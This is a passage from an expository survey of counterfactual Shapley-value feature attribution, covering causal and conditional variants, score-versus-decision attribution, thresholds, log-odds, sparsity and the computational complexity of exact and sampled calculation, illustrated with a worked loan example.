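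Conditioning also needs data that rarely exist. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a person whose value for every feature is unique in the training set. Any one of those values identifies the person, so the first feature in each order gets the whole difference, and averaging over the orders gives every feature an equal share. In the loan example, if the counterfactual were a real customer and nobody else had exactly her income, debt or account age, the three features would get 0.20 each, however the model used them.

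Smoothing can help by counting people with similar values as matches, but the shares then depend on how similar the values must be. Other methods fit a statistical model to the features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models for tabular data, and describes conditional Shapley values as standard in the field. Kumar and colleagues object that such methods add a second model, of how the features relate to one another, to the one being explained.

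Their other objection is again about the choice of players. Suppose a dataset gains an exact copy of an existing column. With conditioning, knowing either column gives the same information as knowing both, regardless of how the model uses them, so the shares change as in the last row of the first table. If the original column is a sensitive feature and the copy is a neutral one that happens to match it, audits with and without the copy will disagree even though the model is effectively the same. Grouping the two columns or placing the copy last in every order restores the original shares, but both remedies require someone to decide that the copy is redundant.

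For a single factual and counterfactual, conditioning also fails to keep this applicant's other circumstances fixed, because it averages over people who share the switched values. An unchanged feature may then get a nonzero attribution. Her postcode may be the same in both inputs, but adding it to what we know about a person can still change the expected score.

### Letting the effects follow

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Causal Shapley Values* that a feature's share should include its effects on other features. They criticise most explanation methods, including counterfactual ones, for ignoring that a change in one feature may cause a change in another.

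Suppose, again with invented facts, that the higher income in the loan example would let the applicant pay her debt down to its counterfactual level, and that the features don't affect one another in any other way. Because the debt now falls too, changing income alone brings the score to 0.65 instead of 0.40, and changing income and account age brings it to 0.80 instead of 0.45. The values of the other coalitions stay the same.

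| Feature | Switching | Causal | Causes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.358 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Debt | 0.183 | 0.025 | 0.000 |
| Account age | 0.058 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| Total | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

Heskes and colleagues also split each contribution into a direct and an indirect effect. If income changes first, its direct effect is the rise from 0.20 to 0.40, and its indirect effect is the further rise to 0.65 that comes from lower debt. Averaged over all orders, income's share of 0.500 consists of 0.358 in direct effects, the only part that switching captures, and 0.142 in indirect effects.

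These numbers are useful to the applicant if a raise would reduce her debt. If she would spend the extra money instead, they attribute far too little to debt. The lender can't determine which is true from the model and the two inputs.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a model of bike rentals in Washington, D.C. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Under switching, the two days get almost the same explanation, mainly temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December. Their causal Shapley values give credit to both season and temperature, and so differ between the two days. The researchers find this more natural but say user studies still have to confirm it.

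Their method doesn't require a complete causal diagram. The user sorts the features into groups, puts the groups in causal order, and specifies whether the features within each group depend on one another through a hidden common cause or through mutual influence. Setting one feature changes the others in its group if they influence one another, but not if they only share a hidden cause. The software package that *shapr* (2025) describes offers both this method and the cause-first one.

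### Putting causes first

The cause-first approach comes from Frye, Rowat and Feige. Their asymmetric Shapley values keep efficiency, additivity and the null player property but drop symmetry, so the average no longer has to weight every order equally. Putting known causes first emphasises root causes, while putting them last emphasises immediate ones. In the second example above, putting x₁ last would give it 0 instead of 1. Frye, Rowat and Feige combine these orders with conditioning, whereas the loan table uses the causal value function.

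In the census experiment, sex had a fairly small average share when all feature orders were allowed. When age, sex, native country and race had to come before the other eight features, such as education and marital status, sex had the largest average share because it predicts much of what comes later. That share was about three percentage points of the model's accuracy. The model was right 85% of the time, while always guessing the more common class would have been right 76% of the time.

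Heskes and colleagues show that a causal assumption can change these shares even when the cause has no effect on the other feature. Their model returns 1 if exactly one of two binary features is present, and each feature is equally likely to be present or absent, independently of the other. The expected output is 1/2 when neither feature or only one is known, and knowing both determines it. When the output is 1, each feature therefore gets 1/4. If the user declares that x₁ comes before x₂, with a causal effect of strength zero, x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1/2. The causal Shapley values that average over all orders stay at 1/4 each.

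Kumar and colleagues consider this kind of sensitivity to prior knowledge a significant limitation. Frye, Rowat and Feige present it as flexibility, because a user who knows only one causal relationship can include just that one. This makes the method easier to use, but it doesn't protect an applicant from a lender who is wrong about the order or picks the order that gives an awkward feature no attribution. Heskes and colleagues recommend putting causes first only when events have a clear order in time.

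### Causal links as players

If a cause always switches before its effects, its attribution never includes what it adds after those effects have switched. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* by making each causal link a player. Their method, DAG-SHAP, compares an input's prediction with the average prediction, but the idea also works for a single input and its counterfactual.

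Suppose the model returns x₁x₂, where x₂ = x₁ + u and u is separate from x₁. Both x₁ and u go from 0 to 1, so x₂ and the output both go from 0 to 2. If causes are changed before their effects, changing x₁ raises x₂ to 1 and the output to 1. Changing u then raises the output by another 1, which is credited to x₂, so the two features get equal shares.

DAG-SHAP has three players here: the link from x₁ to x₂, the link from x₁ to the output, and the link from x₂ to the output. A switched link passes on the counterfactual value of the feature it starts from. The link into x₂ has to switch before the link out of it, which leaves three possible orders.

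| Order of links | x₁ to x₂ | x₁ to output | x₂ to output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ to x₂, x₁ to output, x₂ to output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ to x₂, x₂ to output, x₁ to output | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁ to output, x₁ to x₂, x₂ to output | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Each feature's attribution is the sum of the shares of its outgoing links, so x₁ gets 4/3 and x₂ gets 2/3. This differs from the cause-first result because, in the second order, x₁ acts directly on the output after x₂ has reached its full value.

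The paper's small example is less convincing. The model returns the larger of x₁ and x₂, both features have random components, and DAG-SHAP attributes 3/2 to x₁ and 1/2 to x₂. The calculation starts from an output of 0, but the average output before any intervention is 1. Starting from 1 would give each feature 1/2, so x₁'s larger share depends on starting from 0.

Sun and colleagues also compared the methods on census data, using a neural network. The average error was 0.12 for DAG-SHAP, 0.21 for causal Shapley values over all orders, 0.29 for switching, 0.61 for conditioning and 0.63 for the cause-first method. They computed the correct answers by splitting several causes into separate copies for their direct and indirect effects, applying the cause-first method to the copies and adding up the results. This procedure divides credit by causal link, as DAG-SHAP does, so the test favours DAG-SHAP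 over methods that answer a different question.

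## Explaining the score or explaining the decision

The methods so far all divide a difference in the model's score or expected score. But a refused applicant usually hears only the decision, and a lender can divide that instead by putting F in place of f in the value function:

$$v_F(S)=F\bigl(c_S,\;x_{N\setminus S}\bigr)$$

If the counterfactual turns a refusal into an approval, the empty coalition has value 0 and the full coalition has value 1, so the shares add up to 1.

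In the loan example with a threshold of 0.5, the loan is approved once both income and debt have changed, whether or not account age has. The second of these two changes switches the decision. Income and debt each come second in half of the orders, so each gets 1/2, and account age is a null player and gets 0.

| What the lender divides | Income | Debt | Account age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 31% | 10% |
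| Log-odds of the score | 59% | 30% | 10% |
| Decision at a threshold of 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

The shares of the score and the shares of the decision can differ much more. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, use the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, with approval at a score of 1 or more. When all three features go from 0 to 1, the shares of the score are 6, 6 and 10. Yet A₃ never affects the decision, because it adds to the score only once A₁ or A₂ has changed, and either of those changes is already enough for approval. The shares of the decision are therefore 1/2, 1/2 and 0. An applicant who relied on the score's shares would start by changing A₃, which can't help her get approved.

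Fernández-Loría and colleagues had already applied SHAP to decisions when Albini and colleagues (2023) described this use of F as new to feature attribution.

### The threshold

A lender that moves its threshold changes the shares of the decision but not those of the score. In the loan example there are five possible results:

| Threshold | Changes needed for approval | Income | Debt | Account age |
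|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 to 0.25 | Income or debt | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.25 to 0.40 | Income | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 to 0.45 | Income and one other | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 0.45 to 0.65 | Income and debt | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.65 to 0.80 | All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The two kinds of attribution are closely related. An input with a score of 0.65 passes every threshold from 0 up to 0.65, so its score is the total width of the range of thresholds that it passes. By additivity, a feature's share of the score is then the sum of its shares of the decision, each multiplied by the width of its row. For income, this gives

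$$0.05\cdot\tfrac12+0.15\cdot1+0.05\cdot\tfrac23+0.20\cdot\tfrac12+0.15\cdot\tfrac13\approx0.358$$

which is the share from the original calculation. Dividing the score therefore amounts to explaining the decisions at every threshold between the two scores, including thresholds that no lender uses.

That is a drawback if the threshold is fixed and the applicant only wants to pass it, but an advantage if the lender also uses the score for something else. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) gives the example of a bank that estimates its expected default rate from a model's probabilities and uses the same model to accept or reject applications.

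The decision's shares can also jump. When the threshold rises from 0.64 to 0.66, account age's share goes from 0 to 1/3, even though the applicant and the model are the same. Kumar and Chandran describe a similar jump between two applicants with almost the same features, who can get very different shares if they fall on opposite sides of the boundary.

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) go further in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* and blame the usual value functions for misleading SHAP results. In one of their examples, the output is 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it is 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. The input is (1, 1), so x₁ alone guarantees the output. But with all four possible inputs as the reference, SHAP gives x₁ a share of 0 and x₂ a share of 0.25.

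A single counterfactual doesn't remove the problem. If c is (0, 0), the output falls by 1.5, of which x₂ accounts for 1 and x₁ for only 0.5. Marques-Silva and colleagues would instead give a coalition the value 1 if fixing its features guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take, and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, x₁ gets all the credit. But this measures something different from CounterShapley, because it covers every possible input and not just the mixtures of x and c. x₂ also has a large effect on the output once x₁ has changed, which someone interested in the score would want to know.

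### Probabilities and log-odds

If the score is a probability p, a third option is to explain its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Logistic regression adds up a contribution from each feature to get the log-odds, then converts the total into a probability. Because the conversion curve flattens towards 0 and 1, a model with no interactions in log-odds has interactions in probability.

Suppose an applicant's log-odds of approval are −4, change A adds 3, and change B adds 1.

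| Changes made | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.018 |
| A | −1 | 0.269 |
| B | −3 | 0.047 |
| Both | 0 | 0.500 |

In log-odds, A adds 3 and B adds 1, whichever comes first. In probability, B adds 0.029 if it comes first and 0.231 if it comes second. The pair's interaction dividend is 0.500 − 0.269 − 0.047 + 0.018 ≈ 0.202, about 42% of the total difference of 0.482. The shares in probability are 0.352 for A and 0.130 for B, or 73% and 27% of the difference, compared with 75% and 25% in log-odds.

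An advantage of log-odds is that the shares then match the terms of the model. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) takes this approach for naive Bayes, a classifier that also adds up log-odds. It proves that a person's log-odds contributions and Shapley values differ only by a shift that is the same for everyone. The shift cancels in a comparison between two people, or between a factual input and its counterfactual. More people understand probability, however, which is the reason to use it instead.

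For a single pair and a model additive in log-odds, the choice can't reverse the order of the shares. If A adds more log-odds than B, A gives a higher probability than B whichever other changes came first, so A's share is larger. Each share also keeps its sign. In the loan example, which isn't additive in log-odds, the percentages barely change because the logistic curve is almost straight between 0.20 and 0.80.

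This guarantee does not hold when the reference is a population. Kumar and Chandran study a model with two independent features whose average log-odds are above zero. For a person with average values of both features, the log-odds shares are zero, but the shares of the probability and of the decision are positive. Learning that the person is average removes the uncertainty about her log-odds, which raises the expected probability because the curve from log-odds to probability flattens towards 1. Kumar and Chandran also find cases in which the most important feature differs between the log-odds, the probability and the decision. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) also reports that the features of one model rank differently for the log-odds than for the probability.

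A model with more than two classes raises a further problem, since each class has its own probability. Dividing each probability among the features separately compares that class with all the others combined. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) objects that this ignores the relative sizes of the probabilities.

### Either change or both

Two rows of the threshold table have the same shares, 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but in one the applicant needs either a higher income or lower debt, and in the other she needs both. She therefore can't tell from her shares of the decision whether one change is enough. Averaging over several counterfactuals leaves her with the same uncertainty.

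Fernández-Loría and colleagues found a real case in data from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with a probability above 23%. For one refused applicant, either reducing the loan to the average amount or raising her income to the average would have been enough for approval. If the cutoff had been 2.5 percentage points lower, she would have needed both changes. Each feature had a share of 1/2 in both cases.

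They therefore prefer to list sets of changes. A set counts as an explanation if it switches the decision and no smaller part of it does. Two of their refused applicants had the same most important features according to SHAP, but one had 6 such sets and the other had 15, and they shared only one.

The Shapley value can even give zero to a change that the complete counterfactual needs for approval. In another of their examples, an applicant gets approval with only the first change, only the second, or all three, and with no other combination. Undoing the third change in the complete counterfactual therefore loses the approval. But adding the third change gains the approval in two of the six orders, loses it in two and has no effect in the other two, so its share is 0.

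*Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) uses "counterfactuality" for the property that the sign of a share matches the effect of undoing that one change. The Shapley value has this property if every added change raises the value of the coalition, but not in general. Leave-one-out, which measures the effect of undoing each change, has it by definition. In the loan example with a threshold of 0.5, leave-one-out gives 1 to income, 1 to debt and 0 to account age. Where either income or debt is enough, it gives 0 to all three, so it separates two cases in which the Shapley values are the same. However, leave-one-out is not efficient, because its values add up to 2 in the first case and 0 in the second, while the total is 1 in both.

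### Counting how often features change

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) defend the counting that Lu and Borgonovo criticise. In *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, they score each feature by the fraction of an input's counterfactuals that change it.

Their main evidence for it is that the top features from SHAP and LIME often can't switch a decision. They took 200 random inputs from each of three datasets and let a search program change only one feature. On the German Credit data, none of the three highest-ranked features produced a valid counterfactual in more than half of the attempts, and the rate was often below 30%. When the program could change the 17 features outside the top three together, it almost always succeeded. Comparing one feature with 17 is uneven, but the result does show that a highly ranked feature can't always change the outcome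 by itself.

Counting how often counterfactuals change each feature produces very different rankings. With counterfactuals from DiCE, a program that looks for varied ones, the number of existing credits and the number of dependants were the top two features for 98% of the inputs on German Credit. LIME ranked them 13th and 18th. But counts based on Wachter and colleagues' search agreed more with either SHAP or LIME than with the DiCE counts. A program that looks for variety will change minor features too, so the counts partly reflect how the program searches.

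Researchers still use and extend the method. *FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) counts how often each feature changes across a whole dataset or a group of similar inputs. For 200 severe traffic accidents in Addis Ababa, with ten counterfactuals each, the driver's experience changed most often, in 34% of counterfactuals, and the type of junction ranked third. SHAP swapped these two ranks. The frequencies varied a lot from one accident to another, which is why the paper also looks at smaller groups.

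### Necessary, jointly sufficient and spurious changes

Albini and colleagues compare counting with dividing the decision on a single counterfactual that changes five features. The model approves if

$$x_1\land\bigl(x_2\lor(x_3\land x_4)\bigr)$$

that is, if x₁ is 1 and either x₂ is 1 or both x₃ and x₄ are. The paper has the features go from 1 to 0, but its description of the changes fits the opposite direction, from 0 to 1. The sizes of the shares are the same either way.

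Counting gives all five features the same score. To make the scores add up to 1, Albini and colleagues divide by the number of changes, so each feature gets 1/5. The Shapley value depends on which change turns the refusal into an approval. Leaving out x₅, which the model ignores, there are 24 orders:

| Feature | Orders in which it secures approval | Share of the decision | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
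| x₁ | 14 | 7/12 | 1/5 |
| x₂ | 6 | 3/12 | 1/5 |
| x₃ | 2 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| x₄ | 2 | 1/12 | 1/5 |
| x₅ | 0 | 0 | 1/5 |

Counting the changes doesn't distinguish necessary, jointly sufficient and spurious ones. The change to x₁ is necessary because undoing it loses the approval, whatever else has changed. The changes to x₂, x₃ and x₄ are jointly sufficient, meaning that each belongs to some set that secures approval, but the applicant can do without any one of them. She can drop x₂ if she keeps x₃ and x₄, or drop x₃ and x₄ if she keeps x₂. The change to x₅ is spurious because it never affects the decision.

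### When every change is needed

The two methods agree if the applicant would lose the new decision by undoing any of the counterfactual's changes, alone or together with others. Albini and colleagues call such a counterfactual maximally sparse.

The proof is short. If all K changes are needed, v_F(S) is 0 for every coalition except the full one, which has the value 1. In any order, the first K − 1 changes therefore add nothing and the last one adds 1. Each change comes last in (K − 1)! of the K! orders, so its share is

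$$\phi_i=\frac{(K-1)!}{K!}=\frac1K$$

Counting gives the feature the same score once the count is divided by the number of changes. With several maximally sparse counterfactuals, both methods average these scores, so they still agree.

The words "or together with others" matter. In the example where approval required the first change alone, the second alone, or all three together, undoing any one change from the complete counterfactual loses the approval, but undoing the last two together keeps it. The shares in that example were 1/2, 1/2 and 0, not 1/3 each.

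Albini and colleagues extend the result to other ways of sharing power in a vote, including the Banzhaf value, which weights every coalition equally. The result holds for the Banzhaf value only after rescaling. With three necessary changes, each affects the outcome in only one of the four coalitions it could join, so each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and the total is 3/4 rather than 1.

For a maximally sparse counterfactual, then, the changes can only be ranked by their shares of the score. At a threshold of 0.7, the loan applicant needs all three changes, so each gets 1/3 of the credit for the decision. Their shares of the score differ (60%, 31% and 10%), but these don't measure necessity. In the wine example, both changes were necessary, including the one with a negative share of the score, so each gets 1/2 of the credit for the decision.

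Dropping changes can always make a counterfactual maximally sparse, though there may be several ways to do it. The five-feature example reduces to either {x₁, x₂}, with shares of 1/2 each, or {x₁, x₃, x₄}, with shares of 1/3 each. Dropping changes can also make the counterfactual less plausible, which Albini and colleagues accept because they want to explain the model, not the world.

### The experiments

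Albini and colleagues tested how much each of these choices changes the ranking of features. They trained boosted-tree models on two lending datasets, HELOC and Lending Club, and on Adult, a census dataset about income. For 1,000 examples, they compared the rankings before and after each change using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Modification | Rank correlation |
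|---|---|
| Dividing counts by the number of changes | 0.97–0.99 |
| Decision instead of score | 0.89 |
| Decision instead of score, maximally sparse counterfactuals | 0.94–0.97 |
| Maximally sparse counterfactuals, Shapley values | 0.43–0.84 |
| Maximally sparse counterfactuals, counting | 0.03–0.77 |

Removing unneeded changes made far more difference than switching from the score (apparently the log-odds here) to the decision. The removal affected counting most, as one would expect, since the Shapley value already gives spurious changes little or no credit.

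The correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 are consistent with the theorem, which implies that attributing the decision doesn't rank the changes in a maximally sparse counterfactual. Each ranking in the experiment averages over 100 counterfactuals, so a feature that appears in most of them ranks high whether one attributes the score or the decision. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about whether the two attributions would agree for an applicant with a single counterfactual.

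The researchers also used two tests from Mothilal and colleagues. The "necessity" test measures how often a program finds a valid counterfactual when it may change only the top-ranked features. The "sufficiency" test measures how often it fails to find one when it may change every feature except those. The names refer to the features' original values and the original decision, so a feature scores high on "necessity" when changing it is enough to get a new decision.

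The Shapley-based methods performed about equally well on both tests, whether they divided the score or the decision. The results for counting changes depended substantially on whether the counterfactuals were maximally sparse. Albini and colleagues therefore warn against counting changes without first removing the ones that aren't needed to change the decision.

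## What exact and approximate calculation cost

Running the model usually takes most of the computation in calculating Shapley values, so researchers measure the computation by counting evaluations, the inputs the model has to score. A factual and a counterfactual that differ by K changes can be combined into 2ᴷ inputs, including the original two.

| Changes | Inputs to score | Time at 10,000 scores per second |
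|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | Under a millisecond |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | Under 2 minutes |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 30 hours |
| 109 | About 6.5 × 10³² | About 2 × 10²¹ years |

The last row is the pair of handwritten digits that Belahcen and Mussard used, which differ in 109 pixels.

Meulemeester and colleagues give the total number of mixed inputs as 2ᴷ − 1, which is one too few. Their program scores each mixed input once and stores the result for reuse. Every feature's formula uses all 2ᴷ scores, so with ten changes, a program that stored nothing would run the model 10,240 times instead of 1,024.

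The greedy method tries K changes at the first step, K − 1 at the second and so on, for a total of K(K + 1)/2 evaluations. That is 55 for ten changes and 5,995 for the 109 pixels. However, the result depends on a single order of the changes.

### Why a black box needs every score

If nothing is known about the model except the scores it returns, no exact method can skip any of the mixed inputs. The Shapley formula multiplies the value of each coalition S by a fixed number. In the share of feature i, that number is

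$$\frac{(|S|-1)!\,(K-|S|)!}{K!}\ \text{ if } i\in S,\qquad -\frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\ \text{ if } i\notin S$$

Neither number is ever zero, so changing the score of any one mixed input changes the shares. Suppose the lender in the loan example scores seven of the eight inputs and skips the one with the new income and the new debt. Account age gets 0.058 if the missing score is 0.65, and 0.025 if it is 0.75. The other seven scores are the same in both cases, so the lender can't use them to tell which is right.

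However, a single missing score matters less as K grows. With 20 changes, the score of a coalition of ten features that includes i has a weight of about one in 1.8 million in i's share. A small sample of the mixed inputs can therefore give nearly correct shares, although exact shares require all of them.

### Several references, and the search itself

The number of model evaluations grows with the number of counterfactuals. A hundred counterfactuals with five changed features each need about 3,200 evaluations. But CF-SHAP takes its counterfactuals from real people, who may differ from the applicant in nearly every feature, so leaving out the unchanged features saves little. On HELOC, a dataset with 23 features, 100 such counterfactuals could require 100 × 2²³ evaluations, or about 839 million. Conditioning and causal value functions multiply the number of evaluations again, because the value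 of each coalition is an average over many inputs.

Finding the counterfactual also takes time, which Meulemeester and colleagues leave out of their count. They note that this time varies greatly between search programs. The type of model also affects how hard explanations are to compute. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) reports that explanation problems are much harder for decision lists and decision sets than for decision trees, even though lists and sets seem simpler.

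### Models with few interactions

A user who knows something about the model's structure can often avoid evaluating it exponentially many times. If the changed features don't interact, each feature's share is the rise in score when it changes alone, so K evaluations are enough. This applies to the log-odds of a logistic regression.

If features interact only in pairs, the share of i is its separate effect plus half of each of its pairs' dividends. Changing i first reveals the separate effect, and changing it last reveals the separate effect plus all of those dividends. The average of the two is therefore the exact share:

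$$\phi_i=\tfrac12\bigl[v(\{i\})-v(\varnothing)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]$$

For 109 changes, this takes 220 scores, including those of the factual and the counterfactual. The formula is slightly off in the loan example because there is a three-way dividend of 0.10. It gives 0.375 for income, 0.200 for debt and 0.075 for account age, which add up to 0.65 instead of 0.60.

### Trees

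A decision tree allows an exact calculation however many features interact. Take one leaf, and look at the conditions on the way to it. Some changed features meet their conditions only with the counterfactual value; let there be a of these. Others meet them only with the factual value; let there be b of these. A mixed input reaches the leaf if it has switched all of the first kind and none of the second. (If some feature fails its conditions with both values, no mixed input reaches the leaf.)

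In a random order, a feature of the first kind opens the leaf if the other a − 1 come before it and all b come after it. A feature of the second kind closes the leaf if all a come before it and the other b − 1 come after it. For a leaf with score ℓ, their shares are

$$\ell\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!}\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\ell\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

Adding these up over the leaves gives the exact Shapley values without listing any coalitions. By additivity, each feature's share for a sum of trees is the sum of its shares for the individual trees. A boosted model usually adds its trees' outputs in log-odds, so the shortcut applies to the log-odds and not directly to the probability.

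TreeSHAP, the tree algorithm in the SHAP package, has two common variants, but only the background variant can compare an input with a chosen counterfactual. As *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) explains, this variant compares the input with an explicit set of references, which can be a single row. The path-dependent variant instead uses training statistics stored in the tree. It is faster and more popular, but it can give different explanations for two trees that make identical predictions.

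Albini and colleagues used the background variant for CF-SHAP. They ran their boosted tree models on a rented machine with 32 virtual processors. The table shows the average time per explanation in microseconds.

| References | HELOC | Lending Club | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nearest counterfactuals | 646 | 2,646 | 620 |
| 10 nearest counterfactuals | 189 | 419 | 165 |
| 100 random inputs with a different decision | 597 | 3,015 | 640 |
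| 100 random training inputs | 380 | 2,209 | 408 |

The tree algorithm takes less than a thousandth of a second for the HELOC case that could otherwise need 839 million evaluations. Its running time grows linearly with the number of references but includes a fixed overhead, so ten times as many references take only about three to six times as long.

Finding the neighbours adds little time, partly because the researchers searched a random sample of 10,000 training inputs instead of the whole dataset. They report that CF-SHAP took 4.3% longer on HELOC than using random inputs that received a different decision, but their figures, 646 and 597, give about 8%. CF-SHAP was slightly faster on the other two datasets. A slower search for counterfactuals could easily take longer than the rest of the calculation.

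### Path methods

Aumann-SHAP also needs scores for partial changes. With three features and ten steps each, its grid has 11³ = 1,331 points instead of eight. Belahcen and Mussard group all coalitions of steps that lead to the same grid point instead of listing each one. For an interaction among k features with m steps each, this takes on the order of k(m + 1)ᵏ operations instead of km·2ᵏᵐ. With three features and ten steps each, that is about 4,000 operations instead of 32 billion.

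The paper describes this amount of computation as polynomial, but it grows polynomially only with the number of steps, not with the number of features. With ten steps, an interaction among six features takes about 11 million operations and one among ten features takes about 260 billion. Belahcen and Mussard consider the exact formula practical for up to six features and recommend sampling above ten. They also skip interactions that account for less than 0.5% of the total change. For the digits, they sampled 200 random orders of 1,090 steps (ten per pixel), which requires about 218,000 scores if the program scores the image after every step.

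If the model is differentiable and nobody needs the breakdown by interaction, Integrated Gradients takes much less computation. Evaluating the gradient at 20 to 300 points along one line is enough whether the counterfactual changes three features or 109.

### Which models allow a fast exact method

Computer scientists have worked out which kinds of model can have a fast exact method. "Fast" means polynomial time: the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers doubt that one exists.

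Early results concerned SHAP with conditioning. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020), Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that if the features are independent, calculating SHAP is exactly as hard as calculating the model's average score. If the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset, the problem is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for a class of logical circuits whose structure rules out double counting, again with independent features.

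A comparison of one factual with one counterfactual avoids these averages. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, treat it separately under the name Baseline SHAP:

| Model | One reference | Background dataset | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision tree, sum of trees | Polynomial | Polynomial | Hard |
| Trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard | Hard |
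| Sigmoid neural network | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Recurrent ReLU network | Hard | Hard | Hard |

Conditioning has merits, but the first row shows that it is hard to compute even for a single tree. The difference between the first two rows matters to anyone who wants to divide the decision, rather than the score, among the features. A lender can quickly divide the sum of its trees' outputs, but not necessarily the result of the trees' majority vote.

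The proof that Shapley values are hard to calculate for voting trees starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses, each with three yes-or-no conditions joined by "or", can all be true at once. Each variable becomes a feature that goes from 0 to 1, and one extra feature is added. For each of the m clauses, one tree votes yes if the clause is true and the extra feature is 1. Another m − 1 trees always vote no. A majority therefore needs all m of the first trees, so the model returns 1 only if every clause is true and the extra feature is 1. Switching on the extra feature changes the output for exactly those coalitions that make every clause true. That feature's share is positive if such a coalition exists and zero if none does, so a method that always calculated the share quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

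For sigmoid and recurrent networks, the proofs use weighted votes like the one in Serrano's parliament. Deciding whether a party in such a vote is a null player is already hard, and a network can compute the vote's outcome.

Some restrictions make the hard cases easier. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that SHAP takes polynomial time for an ensemble with a fixed number of trees. The exponent can grow with the number of trees, so this result helps little with a random forest of 500 trees. For neural networks whose weights and activations can each take only two values, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) show in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* that the calculation takes polynomial time if the width is bounded, but stays hard if only the number of layers is fixed, even at a small number. They also prove that the easy cases, such as sums of trees, can be split very efficiently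 among parallel processors.

These results all describe what happens as problems grow. If a counterfactual changes five features, 32 evaluations are enough for any model in the table that switches features one by one.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic have announced that their AI models disproved it, as The News International reported in *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions*. OpenAI published its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. Because one of the proofs above starts from 3-SAT, readers may ask whether the hardness results still hold.

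The results of Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues still hold. They rule out polynomial-time methods if P ≠ NP or, equivalently, P ≠ co-NP, which remains an open question. But the same proof no longer supports the stronger inference that voting trees require exponential time. UA.News reports that OpenAI's algorithm also counts the solutions of such puzzles in less than exponential time. The extra feature's share is a weighted count of solutions, so a faster exact method for some voting models is now conceivable, although the weights depend on the size of each coalition, which a plain count ignores.

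The result on the number of trees suggests that the growing power is unavoidable, but only if two classes of problems, FPT and W[1], differ. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that they do. Its refutation removes that argument but does not show that the classes are the same.

The 2ᴷ count for a black box is unaffected. It follows from the non-zero weights and doesn't depend on any unproved hypothesis.

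### Sampling orders

When K is too large for an exact calculation, the simplest alternative is to average over some of the K! orders instead of all of them:

1. Draw a random order of the K changes.
2. Start from the factual and make the changes in that order, scoring the input after each one.
3. Credit each rise or fall in the score to the feature that has just changed.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each feature's credits.

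Each order needs K − 1 new scores, because the factual and counterfactual scores are already known. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) uses the same procedure to value datasets and notes that it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average.

The credits from every order add up to exactly f(c) − f(x), since each intermediate score appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

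$$\sum_{i}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]=v(N)-v(\varnothing)$$

Averages over several orders have the same total, so a correct total doesn't show that the credits are accurate. In the loan example, taking debt first, then account age, then income gives them credits of 0.05, 0 and 0.55. These add up to the correct total of 0.60, but income's true share is 0.358.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a guaranteed number of orders. If a feature's credit always lies in a range of width R, the average of n orders is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

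$$n\ge\frac{R^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With scores between 0 and 1, a credit can range from −1 to 1, so R = 2. For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence on one feature, n is about 74,000. With 20 changes, sampling then needs 1.4 million scores, more than the 1.05 million for the exact calculation. With 21 changes, sampling needs fewer scores than the exact calculation.

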